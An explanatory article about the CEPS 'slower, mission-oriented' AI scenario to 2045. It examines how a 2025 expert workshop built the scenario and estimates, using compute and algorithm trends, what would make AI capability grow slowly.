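# The slower AI scenario with government-led research and fragmented global governance

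## What does the scenario describe?

The slower, mission-oriented scenario is an imagined future for artificial intelligence (AI) up to 2045. Governments, not companies, set the goals of AI research and focus it on public needs such as health and education. Countries write their own AI rules without aligning them. AI improves gradually and mostly helps people do their jobs rather than replacing them. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues, 2025) named the scenario and describes it most fully. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, published the report in November 2025, after a two-day workshop with 21 experts.

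A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers measure training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. The largest training runs of 2025 likely passed 10²⁶ operations, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the scientific evidence in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A machine doing a trillion operations a second would take about three million years to do that many.

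Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a system that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary, and Aires Gomes and colleagues quote one from the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, rather than offer their own. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this threshold is economic, a world without AGI in OpenAI's sense is almost by definition one in which human labour keeps much of its value.

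### Scenarios and forecasts

*Defining scenario* (2018), a review of how scholars use the word, defines a scenario as a possible and plausible story about the future and the outside forces at work in it, and as one of a set of meaningful alternatives. A scenario differs from a forecast, which is a claim about what will probably happen and can be proved wrong by events. Readers can easily forget the alternatives when one scenario from a set circulates alone.

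The methods differ too. Forecasting models carry past trends forward, sometimes in high, medium and low variants, but always assume that the system works in a fixed way. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), argues that they therefore become less reliable over longer periods, as the system changes. It pictures the future as a cone, with a line through the middle for the continuation of current trends. The range of plausible futures widens with distance from the present and is wide twenty years out. OECD OPSI's *Futures and Foresight* treats foresight as a complement to forecasting, not a replacement for it.

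Aires Gomes and colleagues did not ask their experts which future was most likely or which one they preferred. The slower scenario is therefore not a prediction that could turn out to be wrong in 2045. It does include causal claims that can be tested against evidence, such as the claim that research slows down when governments direct it. The workshop did not assess how probable the scenario as a whole is.

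### Who paid for the project

The report is part of a larger CEPS project called "European Ecosystem of Excellence in AI" and does not name a funder. CEPS's *Welcome to AI World* (2024), which announces an online atlas from the same project, names the funder as google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. The project's own page, CEPS's *European Ecosystem of Excellence in AI*, includes the words "Google Foundation" without explanation. The money probably came from a €5 million fund for European think tanks, civil society groups and universities, which Google's president of global affairs announced in November 2023. Walker (2023), in *Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe*, listed CEPS among the first recipients but did not say how much it would receive. Work began in January 2024, according to the programme of CEPS's *Final Conference* (2025), where a public-affairs lead from Google sat on one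 of the panels.

None of this shows that Google shaped the scenarios. CEPS attributes the views to the authors alone, and the future in which companies lead involves mass displacement, which doesn't make company leadership look appealing. Still, Google has an interest in whether policymakers believe that public direction slows AI, and the authors should have told readers who paid.

### The four drivers

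Scenario builders call a factor a driver if they consider it both important and uncertain, and they draw it as an axis with two ends. Aires Gomes and colleagues chose four drivers.

Global governance ranges from coordinated to fragmented. When it is coordinated, international forums set shared priorities, standards work across borders, and countries jointly oversee the use of AI. When it is fragmented, countries agree on neither priorities nor safeguards, and each takes its own measures against risk. Coordination is not necessarily benign, since it could also come about because certain non-democratic countries dominate.

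The direction of research ranges from market-driven to government-driven, depending on who sets the agenda. A government-driven programme can therefore still pay private firms to do the work. In the market-driven case, private capital and large technology companies lead. They may keep their models closed to protect intellectual property and favour short-term profit, though healthy competition could also bring quick progress and satisfied users. Governments might instead favour open-source development, public computing infrastructure and mission-oriented research, which is publicly directed and has a stated social goal and a target, such as preventing a disease. Under geopolitical pressure, however, governments might choose secrecy and put defence ahead of global problems.

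The pace of capability growth ranges from exponential to logarithmic. In exponential growth, each gain is larger than the last by a constant factor. In logarithmic growth, each equal addition of time or resources brings a smaller gain than the last. If capability followed the logarithm of time, the progress made between year 1 and year 2 would take two years to repeat (until year 4), then four (until year 8), then eight (until year 16). Growth would keep slowing but never stop. The authors use "logarithmic" more loosely. Their definition of the driver describes a plateau, with capabilities at or slightly above their 2025 level, but the text they gave the workshop describes AI advancing steadily. They give no measure of capability for either. Twenty years of small gains would produce a quite different world from a standstill at the 2025 level, and some claims about the scenario hold in only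 one of the two.

The effect on work ranges from automation, where AI does a task in the worker's place, to augmentation, where AI helps the worker do it. Extensive automation could displace enough labour by 2045 to cause unemployment across the economy. Augmentation strengthens a worker's judgement, creativity or social skills and creates new kinds of jobs, though the authors expect retraining and possibly more inequality in this case too. The participants found the two hard to separate, because a tool that helps a worker usually does so by automating part of the job.

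### Inside the slower scenario

The organisers gave the experts a paragraph describing the slower scenario before they discussed it, so much of what a reader might take for a finding was a premise. In the paragraph, AGI is absent, which lessens the need for global coordination. Governments lead research and direct it towards health, education and democratic resilience. AI advances without dramatic leaps and augments workers, and labour stays central to production. Investment goes into retraining, the redesign of work and applications for particular fields. National priorities compete and standards diverge. Governments or blocs (countries or groups of countries that share AI rules, suppliers and standards) fit the technology to their own values, and may race one another as the superpowers once did in space. The paragraph also describes the scenario as "potentially more socially cohesive".

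The experts assumed that AGI would fail to arrive and that a slow world would be kinder, then worked out what else might be true. *Through the silicon crystal ball*, written later by two of the report's co-writers (Kyosovska and Crichton-Miller, 2026), blurs the distinction between these starting assumptions and the experts' own conclusions. It presents four dimensions that participants "fleshed out", including public missions and the central place of labour, but the organisers had supplied both of these.

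The participants added that programmes like Horizon, the EU's research fund, would send most of their funding to academic research. Governments would run central computing capacity for public researchers and small firms, and would offer selected companies high-quality European private data in return for work on specific objectives. But the participants also expected slower-growing AI to need less data and large datasets to lose much of their strategic value, which would leave governments with little to bargain with.

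The participants added disease prevention, environmental targets and tools for public administration to the missions in the premise. They discussed making AI applications compulsory in health, safety and education, with rigorous checks that they work. Some also expected governments to use AI for "law & order", meaning surveillance, militarisation and border enforcement. The four drivers don't rule this out, because government-driven research lets governments choose the missions without limiting which ones they choose.

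The experts who worked on the geopolitical half of the exercise gave the harshest account of the blocs. They pictured states building self-reliant AI systems and even destroying transatlantic data cables, an authoritarian bloc using social credit scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour), and record defence spending. Some envisaged global war. Others objected that fragmentation could encourage innovation inside each bloc, since states could resist dominant powers, and the discussion ended with the possibility of states that keep their autonomy and protect democratic rights. The group that later worked out a European policy for the slower scenario described a much calmer world, in which Europe sells "trustworthy AI" to users who want reliability. The AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, remains the cornerstone of regulation, although lobbyists blame it for the slow pace. These accounts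 are hard to reconcile, since record defence budgets would compete with the health missions for the same public money.

AI has modest capabilities in this scenario. Participants called it "efficiency AI" or "meagre AI", a technology that makes tasks easier without big leaps. They attributed the slowdown to several causes, including cautious governments and scarce energy. AI systems at the logarithmic end are, by the paper's definition, assistive tools that perform narrow tasks under human supervision.

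Kyosovska and Crichton-Miller describe mostly small, "boutique" companies that compete for public contracts. Some businesses would develop their own tools, some would build services on top of foundation models (large general models that developers adapt to many uses), and others would rent AI from outside providers. The scenario leaves open who trains the foundation models. This is an odd gap, because training uses most of the compute, and if a few large companies supplied the boutiques with models, the market would be very different from the one described.

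Employment remains the normal way to earn a living, but its rewards shift. Participants expected office and service workers to gain most from tools that support thinking, and manual workers to gain little beyond safety aids such as wearable sensors. But they also expected white-collar employment to shrink, especially in jobs that need only medium-level skills, and physical and care work to grow. Manual labour could gain in relative value because AI cannot do it. Even AI that augments workers could reduce the total number of jobs. Aires Gomes and colleagues attribute such losses to efficiency gains, which let fewer people do the same work, while Kyosovska and Crichton-Miller attribute them to weaker demand across the economy. The slow pace gives workers time to retrain or, if they are older and cannot acquire the new skills, to retire early.

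### The market-led scenario

The contrasting future in the CEPS report takes the opposite position on every driver. Companies lead, capability grows exponentially, and global standards serve as guardrails on AGI, while automation spreads faster than governments can reform. CEPS calls the slower scenario FGLA and the market-led one CMEA, after the initials of their driver positions. The last two rows of the table come from the participants, and the others come from the premises.

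| | Slower scenario | Market-led scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Fragmented; blocs set divergent standards | Coordinated; international forums set safety and interoperability standards |
| Direction of research | Governments, towards public missions | Companies, towards profit |
| Pace of capability | Logarithmic; steady, without leaps | Exponential |
| Effect on work | Augmentation; labour stays central | Automation of routine and cognitive tasks; rapid displacement |
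| AGI | Absent | A live prospect, behind global guardrails |
| Companies | Many small specialists competing for public contracts | Owners of AI infrastructure, with political power of their own |
| Main worries | Bureaucratic inertia, misuse by the state, uneven gains | Concentrated wealth, and redistribution that comes too late |

Four drivers with two ends each allow sixteen combinations, and the organisers carried two of them forward. Those two differ on all four drivers, so no contrast between the columns can be attributed to any single one. For example, the gentler labour market in the left column might result from public direction of research, or equally from slow capability growth alone, whoever directed the research.

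### An invented example

The following case is invented, but participants did name health diagnostics as a showcase for public AI, and divergent standards are part of the scenario's premise.

In 2038 an EU health mission aims to halve the number of undetected cases of kidney disease within ten years. It pays a university hospital and a company of forty people to build a program that looks for early signs of the disease in photographs of the retina. The program marks suspicious images, and a doctor decides what to do about them. The mission also opens hospital records for training the program. A European regulator certifies the program after checking where the training data came from and how often it makes mistakes for different groups of patients. Public health services buy the program.

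The company then finds a customer in another bloc, a hospital chain. The regulator there does not recognise the European certificate. It requires a new trial on local patients, training data that stays inside the bloc, and an underlying model from a domestic supplier. A different underlying model makes different mistakes, so the second regulator can learn very little from the European trial. Certification would take two years and cost more than the company earns in a year, so the company does not enter that market. Three years later the other bloc's own health mission pays for a program that does nearly the same job, and the doctors who use one program never see the error reports from the other.

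## How was the scenario built, and what can it show?

In the kidney-disease example, divided rules keep a useful program out of a second market. The CEPS workshop's organisers combined slow, government-led AI with divided rules after the experts had voted. The experts never concluded that the two would occur together. How much the scenario can show therefore depends on who made each decision and when.

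### The first day

CEPS researchers began with desk research. They listed factors that affect Europe's AI ecosystem, grouped them and settled on the four drivers. They then drew two grids. The "macro" grid crossed global governance with the direction of research, and the "micro" grid crossed the pace of capability growth with the effect on work. The researchers wrote a short sketch of the world in 2045 for each of the eight quadrants.

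Of the 21 experts, 15 came from outside CEPS, including staff of the OECD, LinkedIn, KPMG Belgium and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. The other six worked at CEPS, and four of them both took part in the discussion and helped write the report. The other four authors moderated or took notes.

The experts chose the macro or the micro group according to their interests, and the organisers balanced the groups by size and gender. Each group checked its four sketches and added detail. To help the experts imagine the period, the moderators asked for "headlines from 2045" and posed questions such as how decision-making works in that world and what norms apply to AI. One contribution, about a world of coordinated governance and government-driven research, described scientists who waste taxes on teaching AI to juggle but who also cure cancer.

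The groups then reviewed each other's work. Reviewers put blue dots on features that followed logically from the drivers and red dots on those that looked like fallacies. After a discussion, the original group decided how to respond to the criticism. The quadrant with coordinated governance and market-driven research changed a good deal. It first described weak states and standards led by technology companies, but after the review it became more hopeful, with governments enforcing the rules. In another quadrant, reviewers objected that implanted identity chips were not specific to coordinated, government-driven research, but the group kept them as a likely product of powerful states with advanced technology.

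Reviewing by dots can catch a contradiction within a sketch. It cannot catch a mistaken belief that both groups share.

### The linking vote

At the end of the first day, the experts connected the two grids by judging which micro quadrant would most likely follow from each macro quadrant, and which macro quadrant would most likely have led to each micro quadrant. They thought about this alone, discussed it in pairs and small groups, and then voted. The moderators tallied the votes on flipcharts without further debate.

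The experts tied market-driven research to exponential growth and automation, and government-driven research to logarithmic growth and augmentation, a result Aires Gomes and colleagues describe as "strong and consistent". The experts reasoned that competition between privately funded companies rewards speed and scale, while pressure to cut costs leads firms to replace workers. They saw governments as wanting to avoid social disruption. Governments attach conditions to research, put public value first and insist on human oversight, which slows development and favours tools that assist workers.

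The paper cites OpenAI's charter to support the market half of this reasoning. A charter states what a company hopes to build, which is weak evidence of how soon the company will build it. The paper concedes that the result seems to assume companies can reach AGI. AI might instead enter a "winter", a long period of stalled progress, however much money and freedom companies had.

Most of the experts expected organising research around missions to slow AI down, but a minority thought that governments could also produce exponential growth if they used missions, pooled resources efficiently and avoided political inertia. Some experts also dissented on governance, arguing either that common rules could speed up markets by lowering compliance costs, or that different rules in different places could leave room for niche innovations and make the whole system more resilient.

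The CEPS report contains no vote counts, so readers cannot tell how many experts dissented. Even full counts would not show how confident the experts were, because each expert picked only the most likely of four quadrants. If every expert gave logarithmic growth with augmentation a 40% chance under government-driven research, and gave each of the three alternatives 20%, the vote would be unanimous even though every expert thought that pairing was more likely to be wrong than right. The experts had also talked to one another before they voted, so their 21 votes are weaker evidence than 21 independent opinions.

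The definitions of the drivers may also have influenced the vote. In the report, the market-driven path could enable "quick AI development", and tighter safety regulation is a possible cause of a plateau. If the experts read similar wording before voting, it had already linked these drivers to the pace of AI development.

### How fragmentation entered the scenario

The vote did not settle how the scenarios should treat governance. According to the paper, the experts expected the pace of AI progress and its effect on work to depend on who directs research, regardless of whether countries coordinate their rules. Four combinations of research leadership and governance were therefore compatible with the vote, and the organisers met after the first day to choose two.

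| | Coordinated governance | Fragmented governance |
|---|---|---|
| Market-driven research, exponential growth, automation | Kept: the market-led scenario | Discarded |
| Government-driven research, logarithmic growth, augmentation | Discarded | Kept: the slower scenario |

The organisers deliberately paired the slow, worker-friendly chain with fragmented governance and the fast, disruptive one with coordinated governance. They thought the more obvious, opposite pairings would produce caricatures of a utopia and a dystopia, and they wanted some tension within each future. This is ordinary good practice. GO-Science advises facilitators to steer a workshop away from both extremes, because most futures will mix appealing and disturbing features.

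Fragmented governance was a design choice in this scenario. The exercise did not find that it accompanies slow, government-led AI. The summary of the CEPS report obscures this by using the word "emerged" for the two futures, whereas Kyosovska and Crichton-Miller write that the organisers chose them. On the second day, participants named divided governance among the causes of slow growth, since it could lead to splintered standards, duplicated work and smaller markets. But they had already been given a text that combined the two, and they were looking for reasons why it might be true.

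The discarded combinations would have been informative. A world of rival blocs in which companies race ahead is arguably closer to 2025 than either future CEPS kept. A world of government-led research under common rules would have helped show which features of the slower scenario depend on divided governance.

### One quadrant, two descriptions

The macro group explored fragmented governance with government-driven research on the first day, before anyone attached a pace of growth or an effect on work to it. Some of its members expected social well-being to decline, in addition to the severed data cables, record defence spending and possible global war. One suggested an AI winter in which public investment abandons Europe's small AI companies. Another imagined the EU becoming a theme park, as its only way to stay relevant beside the United States and China. Global conflict was the dominant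 theme in both quadrants with government-driven research, slightly more so in the fragmented one. Some participants suggested that the best future was coordinated governance with market-driven research, a combination that later became the macro half of the market-led scenario.

The organisers included little of this in the text they handed out on the second day. They kept the geopolitical tension but left out war, sabotage and defence spending. In that text they called this world only "potentially" more cohesive, but in their account of how they chose the two futures they write that "social cohesion remains strong".

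The gentler tone matches the micro group's work. Its members had compared slow growth with augmentation to the development of the car, which improved steadily without transforming itself. They welcomed the slower pace, but said social stability would depend on steady investment in learning and on inclusive governance of the technology. The slower scenario combines this hopeful account of work with a grim account of world politics, and the handout presents both in a hopeful tone.

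Most of what the experts had said about the geopolitical half pointed away from cohesion. The organisers could answer that the macro group had not fixed the pace of AI, so some of its members may have imagined states armed with very powerful systems, and that slower AI might give states less to fight over. But states can cut cables and raise defence budgets without AGI, and the report does not describe the experts considering whether slow growth would calm the conflicts they had pictured.

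### What a coherent story proves

The dots and the linking vote both test whether the parts of a story fit together. They can rule out incoherent stories, but many coherent stories are false, and people disagree about which stories are coherent.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, used a more formal method to build its set of scenarios, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, between August 2024 and April 2025. Its researchers started with 25 factors and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. They dropped job loss, for example, because it depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are. If each factor is either true or false, the nine factors have 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The researchers looked at factors in pairs and triplets, discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. They then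 revised the stories over several months with comments from 20 experts.

By that standard, the CEPS grids have a flaw. GO-Science also advises scenario builders to choose axes that are independent of each other, but the linking vote showed that the experts saw three of the four CEPS drivers as moving together. They thought they could infer the pace of growth and the effect on work from who directed research. If they were right, those two are consequences of the direction of research, and the exercise had only two drivers. Otherwise, the slower scenario combines features that need not occur together.

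The formal procedure still required judgement. CFG discarded as unrealistic any future in which the United States and China were in an AI arms race but AI could not greatly speed up AI research, reasoning that without such rapid gains AI would probably not become an urgent matter of national security. The CEPS handout, however, combines slow growth with a possible race between blocs. Its rivalry is milder than the one CFG defined, but the two teams still had different ideas about how much hostility is plausible when AI advances slowly.

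The choice of experts also matters. CFG excluded people with direct ties to industry to keep commercial interests out, but still warned that its group might underrepresent some perspectives. CEPS invited industry, and the organisations it names include an employers' body for staffing agencies but no trade union, although half of the exercise was about work. None of the named organisations is Chinese, although rival blocs are central to the scenario. Three participants remained anonymous, so these gaps may be smaller than they look. *Foresight in practice*, a factsheet from EEAC, a network of European environmental advisory councils, treats complete neutrality as nearly impossible because the choice of topics, participants and scenarios introduces bias.

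Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) give an example of biased scenario selection in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. Of the 15 national planning scenarios that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used, 12 concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of what the government should be able to do. They recommend fixing the axes in advance and writing a scenario for every combination, which makes the remaining bias easier to see. To follow this advice, CEPS would have had to develop at least the four combinations in the table.

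Adding detail to a story makes it easier to picture but cannot make it more probable. A world with slow AI, government-led research and boutique companies cannot be more probable than a world with slow AI and government-led research. People often judge the more detailed story to be more probable, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Headlines from 2045 encourage this mistake because they present invented events as news.

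### Scenarios as tests of policy

A scenario can be useful without being probable. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models drafted under human direction, compares the use of AI forecasts with defence planning. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. They look for plausible situations that would matter a great deal and be hard to handle unprepared.

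Planning only for the most likely future can also go badly wrong. Mengesha and colleagues recount that pandemic influenza topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not account for transmission by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19, and an official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios.

For this purpose, GO-Science describes a test in which a team places one policy in each scenario in turn and asks whether it is robust, redundant or in need of change. EU Policy Lab, which promotes foresight within the European Commission, recommends the same kind of test. On the second day of the CEPS workshop, the organisers mixed the two groups and gave each new group one future. The groups then did a backcasting exercise, working back from the imagined 2045 to the policies that would make the best of it. The workshop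 report does not describe either group testing its policies in the other future.

Backcasting was also an awkward choice because, in GO-Science's definition, it starts from a preferred future, and the CEPS participants had to start from futures that nobody had picked as desirable. The CEPS report acknowledges that this was conceptually difficult. Only weeks before it came out, two of its authors, Nurski and Monaco, had presented foresight and backcasting as separate tools in *Preparedness in the labour market* (2025).

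Still, readers can make a rough version of the missing test by comparing the two groups' proposals. Both groups wanted support for retraining, investment in computing infrastructure and some way to tax the gains from AI, so those policies look fairly robust. Only the slower-future group proposed early retirement for older workers who cannot acquire AI skills, which would do little in the market-led future, where AI displaces people long before retirement age. The market-led group repeatedly proposed universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which would be expensive in a world where most people still live from their work. This comparison doesn't depend on how probable either future is, or on whether the experts were right about what causes slow growth.

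Policymakers do have to notice which future they are in. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to set observable triggers for changing their plans. Two of their examples are AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. They argue that either event would require planners to revise the assumptions behind scenarios in which AGI is far off. Aires Gomes and colleagues set no such triggers, so a government that planned around the slower scenario would have to decide for itself when to abandon it.

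## What would make AI capability grow slowly?

A government planning around the slower scenario would need a way to tell whether AI was still improving slowly. The CEPS wording could mean a plateau, logarithmic growth or steady growth, and each requires different inputs of money, chips and ideas.

### A scale for capability

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, rarely stay informative for more than a year or two, because early models score close to zero and later models score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by combining many benchmarks, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate a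 capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when the two are equal, and its score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the difficulty.

On the published index, OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The 24-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is a convenient unit because many people have used both.

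### Why the inputs have to multiply

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the training compute, effective compute triples without any new chips.

Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Extending this to effective compute gives a simple formula:

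C = a + b × log₁₀(E)

Here C is the index score, E is effective compute, a sets the starting level, and b is the number of points the index gains when E grows tenfold. Going from 10 units of E to 100 adds the same b points as going from 1 to 10, but takes ten times as much extra compute. How capability changes over time therefore depends on how effective compute grows. In the table, C₀ is the score at the start, t is the number of years since then, and s is the yearly step.

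| Growth in capability | Formula | What effective compute does | Illustrative gain in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | C = C₀ | Stays the same | None |
| Logarithmic | C = C₀ + b × log₁₀(1 + t) | Grows by its starting amount every year | About 17 points |
| Equal yearly steps | C = C₀ + s × t | Multiplies by the same factor every year | About 90 points |

The gains assume that b is 12.8 and that, in the last row, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.3 each year. The worked example below derives both numbers.

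Developers have been multiplying their effective compute, so the index has risen in roughly equal steps. For growth to become logarithmic, they would have to add a fixed amount of compute each year instead. If that amount equaled their starting compute, they would have 21 times as much after twenty years, and the index would have gained about 17 points. At its recent pace, the index gains that much in about fourteen months.

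### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best models have improved by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6. We assume that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, slightly below the estimate of about 3.5 in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025).

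Effective compute then grows by a factor of 5 × 3 = 15 each year. The base-10 logarithm of 15 is 1.176, so a gain of 15 points a year means b is 15 ÷ 1.176, or about 12.8 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

Suppose spending on training rises by only 10% a year and chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per euro each year. Training compute then grows by a factor of 1.1 × 1.4 = 1.54 a year. If algorithms still become 3 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows by a factor of 4.6 a year and the index gains about 8.5 points a year. If algorithmic progress also slows to a factor of 1.5 a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.3 and the index gains about 4.6 points.

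So investment could almost stop growing and AI would still improve at more than half its recent pace, as long as new ideas kept coming at the same rate. Even at 4.6 points a year, the models of 2045 would be ahead of those of 2025 by nearly four times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That would be slow compared with 2026, but it is hard to reconcile with the "meagre AI" that the CEPS participants imagined.

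The most uncertain value is b, the number of index points gained per tenfold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues estimated it directly from three families of Meta's Llama models in which only the scale of training varied. Converted to index points, their average is about 9, with a range from 6.6 to 11. A lower b means that better algorithms contributed more of the past gains, and their central estimate for algorithmic progress is indeed higher, at a factor of 6 a year. But estimates from the three families ranged from 1 to 50, so the data barely constrain the split between compute and algorithms. With b at 9, the slowest case in the example yields 3.3 points a year instead of 4.6.

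The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for reaching correct answers, and inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. Both are newer sources of progress that became more important with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they reply. A b of 12.8 may be too high, because some of the gains it is based on may have come from these sources rather than from ordinary training. Epoch's figure for models without reasoning is 6 points a year, which would put b at about 5 and the slowest case at less than 2 points a year.

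A point on the index has no fixed meaning, unlike a degree of temperature. The underlying tests also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and a single number doesn't show where a model is specialised. Anthropic's models, for instance, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that used images.

### Chips and power

The CEPS participants suggested that scarce resources could make even small improvements uneconomic. Chip supply is still growing quickly, though more slowly than training compute has. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of the institute's findings, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the largest training runs kept growing 5 times a year, each would use twice as large a share of the world's AI compute as the largest run of the year before. OpenAI,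 Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together used 20–30% of that compute in 2025. They can take a larger share and move chips from experiments to training, but the share used by the largest run can't double every year for long.

Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have also grown longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers would reach that limit around 2027. They would then need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the old rate.

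If growth in training compute slowed to match chip sales, which grow 2.5-fold a year, and algorithms still improved 3-fold a year, the formula would give about 11 points a year instead of 15. Chip supply alone therefore doesn't produce the slower scenario unless growth in chip sales also slows a great deal.

Electricity has not stopped the expansion of data centres so far. The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarised an analysis of the war in Iran. According to that analysis, a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centres and disrupt investment from the Gulf but probably wouldn't derail the build-out. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* describes a study of the trend to 2030, commissioned by Google DeepMind, which found that developers could probably overcome the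 limits on compute, power and data. However, the slower scenario runs to 2045, so the trend could last until 2030 and still break well before the scenario ends.

### Money

Investors may slow AI before physical limits do. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will wait to see returns before each increase in spending, and that the waits will get longer as the sums grow. A company can rent chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A very large data centre takes one to three years, and a new factory for advanced chips takes four to five. Epoch estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay, so that a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of around 2030, as the earlier trend suggested.

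The effect could be smaller, according to the essay, which uses figures up to mid-2025. Builders can shorten lead times, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Developers can also keep training compute growing fivefold each year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips.

Spending has not slowed as predicted. According to Epoch's running list, compute spending is growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI, whereas the essay had assumed 2.2 for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In May 2026, Epoch found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Growing demand doesn't show that customers pay enough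 to repay the investment.

Some CEPS participants thought an "AI bubble" could burst. Under the formula, a single crash would matter less than how fast spending grew afterwards. If a crash cut the compute available for training by nine-tenths, new models would score 12.8 points lower than they otherwise would have, a loss of about ten months of progress at the recent pace. Models that companies had already trained would keep working. A crash would produce the slower scenario only if investors stayed cautious for most of two decades.

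### Data

Larger models need more text to learn from. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text and will grow 50% by 2030. Images, audio and video could plausibly triple the data available for training.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a post on an online forum, gives a less hopeful calculation. Many current models are sparse, meaning they use only a small part of their parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for any given token. They may need far more text per active parameter than older models did. The post suggests that a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations would ideally use 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023, much of it of poor quality. Developers can reuse the same text up to about five times without much loss.

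Five passes over 240 trillion tokens give 1,200 trillion, three times the ideal amount for the post's model. The ideal amount of text grows roughly with the square root of compute, so three times the text supports nine times the compute, or about 3.6 × 10²⁸ operations. The largest training run that Epoch knew of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would run short of text around 2028.

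Capability would still grow despite this, because developers could train on model-written text or use reinforcement learning, which relies more on problems with checkable answers than on large amounts of text. But extra compute would improve capability less than it does now, which means a lower b.

### The limits of present methods

Progress could also slow if the current way of building AI runs out of improvements. The main evidence comes from the last change of method, the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress. Three showed strong signs of acceleration, and two straight lines fit them best, one for models without reasoning and another, two to three times steeper, for reasoning models. The exception was WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

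The three measures that accelerated all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The public missions in the slower scenario involve tasks of this kind. Nobody can check automatically whether a lesson helped a child or whether an official treated a claimant fairly. AI could therefore improve quickly in mathematics but slowly in education and public administration.

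If developers exhausted the gains from reasoning, progress might return to its earlier pace of 6 to 8 points a year. This is a more realistic route to slow growth than a complete halt, because AI has already progressed at that pace, even while training compute was growing fivefold each year.

A shortage of compute could also slow progress in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many measured gains from algorithms may be a consequence of larger training runs, because some methods save little compute at small scale and a great deal at large scale. If so, compute and algorithms would slow together, and the lower figure in the worked example is more realistic than the higher one.

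In an older report, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also thought that better hardware and algorithms were unlikely to make up fully for slower growth in compute. It expected researchers to turn towards specific applications instead, and gave the example of AlphaFold, which made great progress on a long-standing problem in biology without record amounts of compute. This complicates the CEPS experts' link between public missions and slow AI, because a shortage of compute could cause both slower progress and a turn to mission-like applications, whoever set the agenda.

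### What a compute slowdown would delay

Whitfill and colleagues have modelled such a slowdown. They measure capability by time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, developed the measure for software tasks. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months.

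Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve as developers use more compute for experiments. New ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, so experiments must keep growing to sustain the same rate of progress. Since horizons and research compute both grew at constant rates in the past, the model implies that the two rates are proportional:

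future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth. The worked example fits this rule fairly well. In it, training compute growth drops from 5 times a year to 1.54 times, which is 27% of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. 27% of 15 points a year is about 4, close to the 4.6 in the example.

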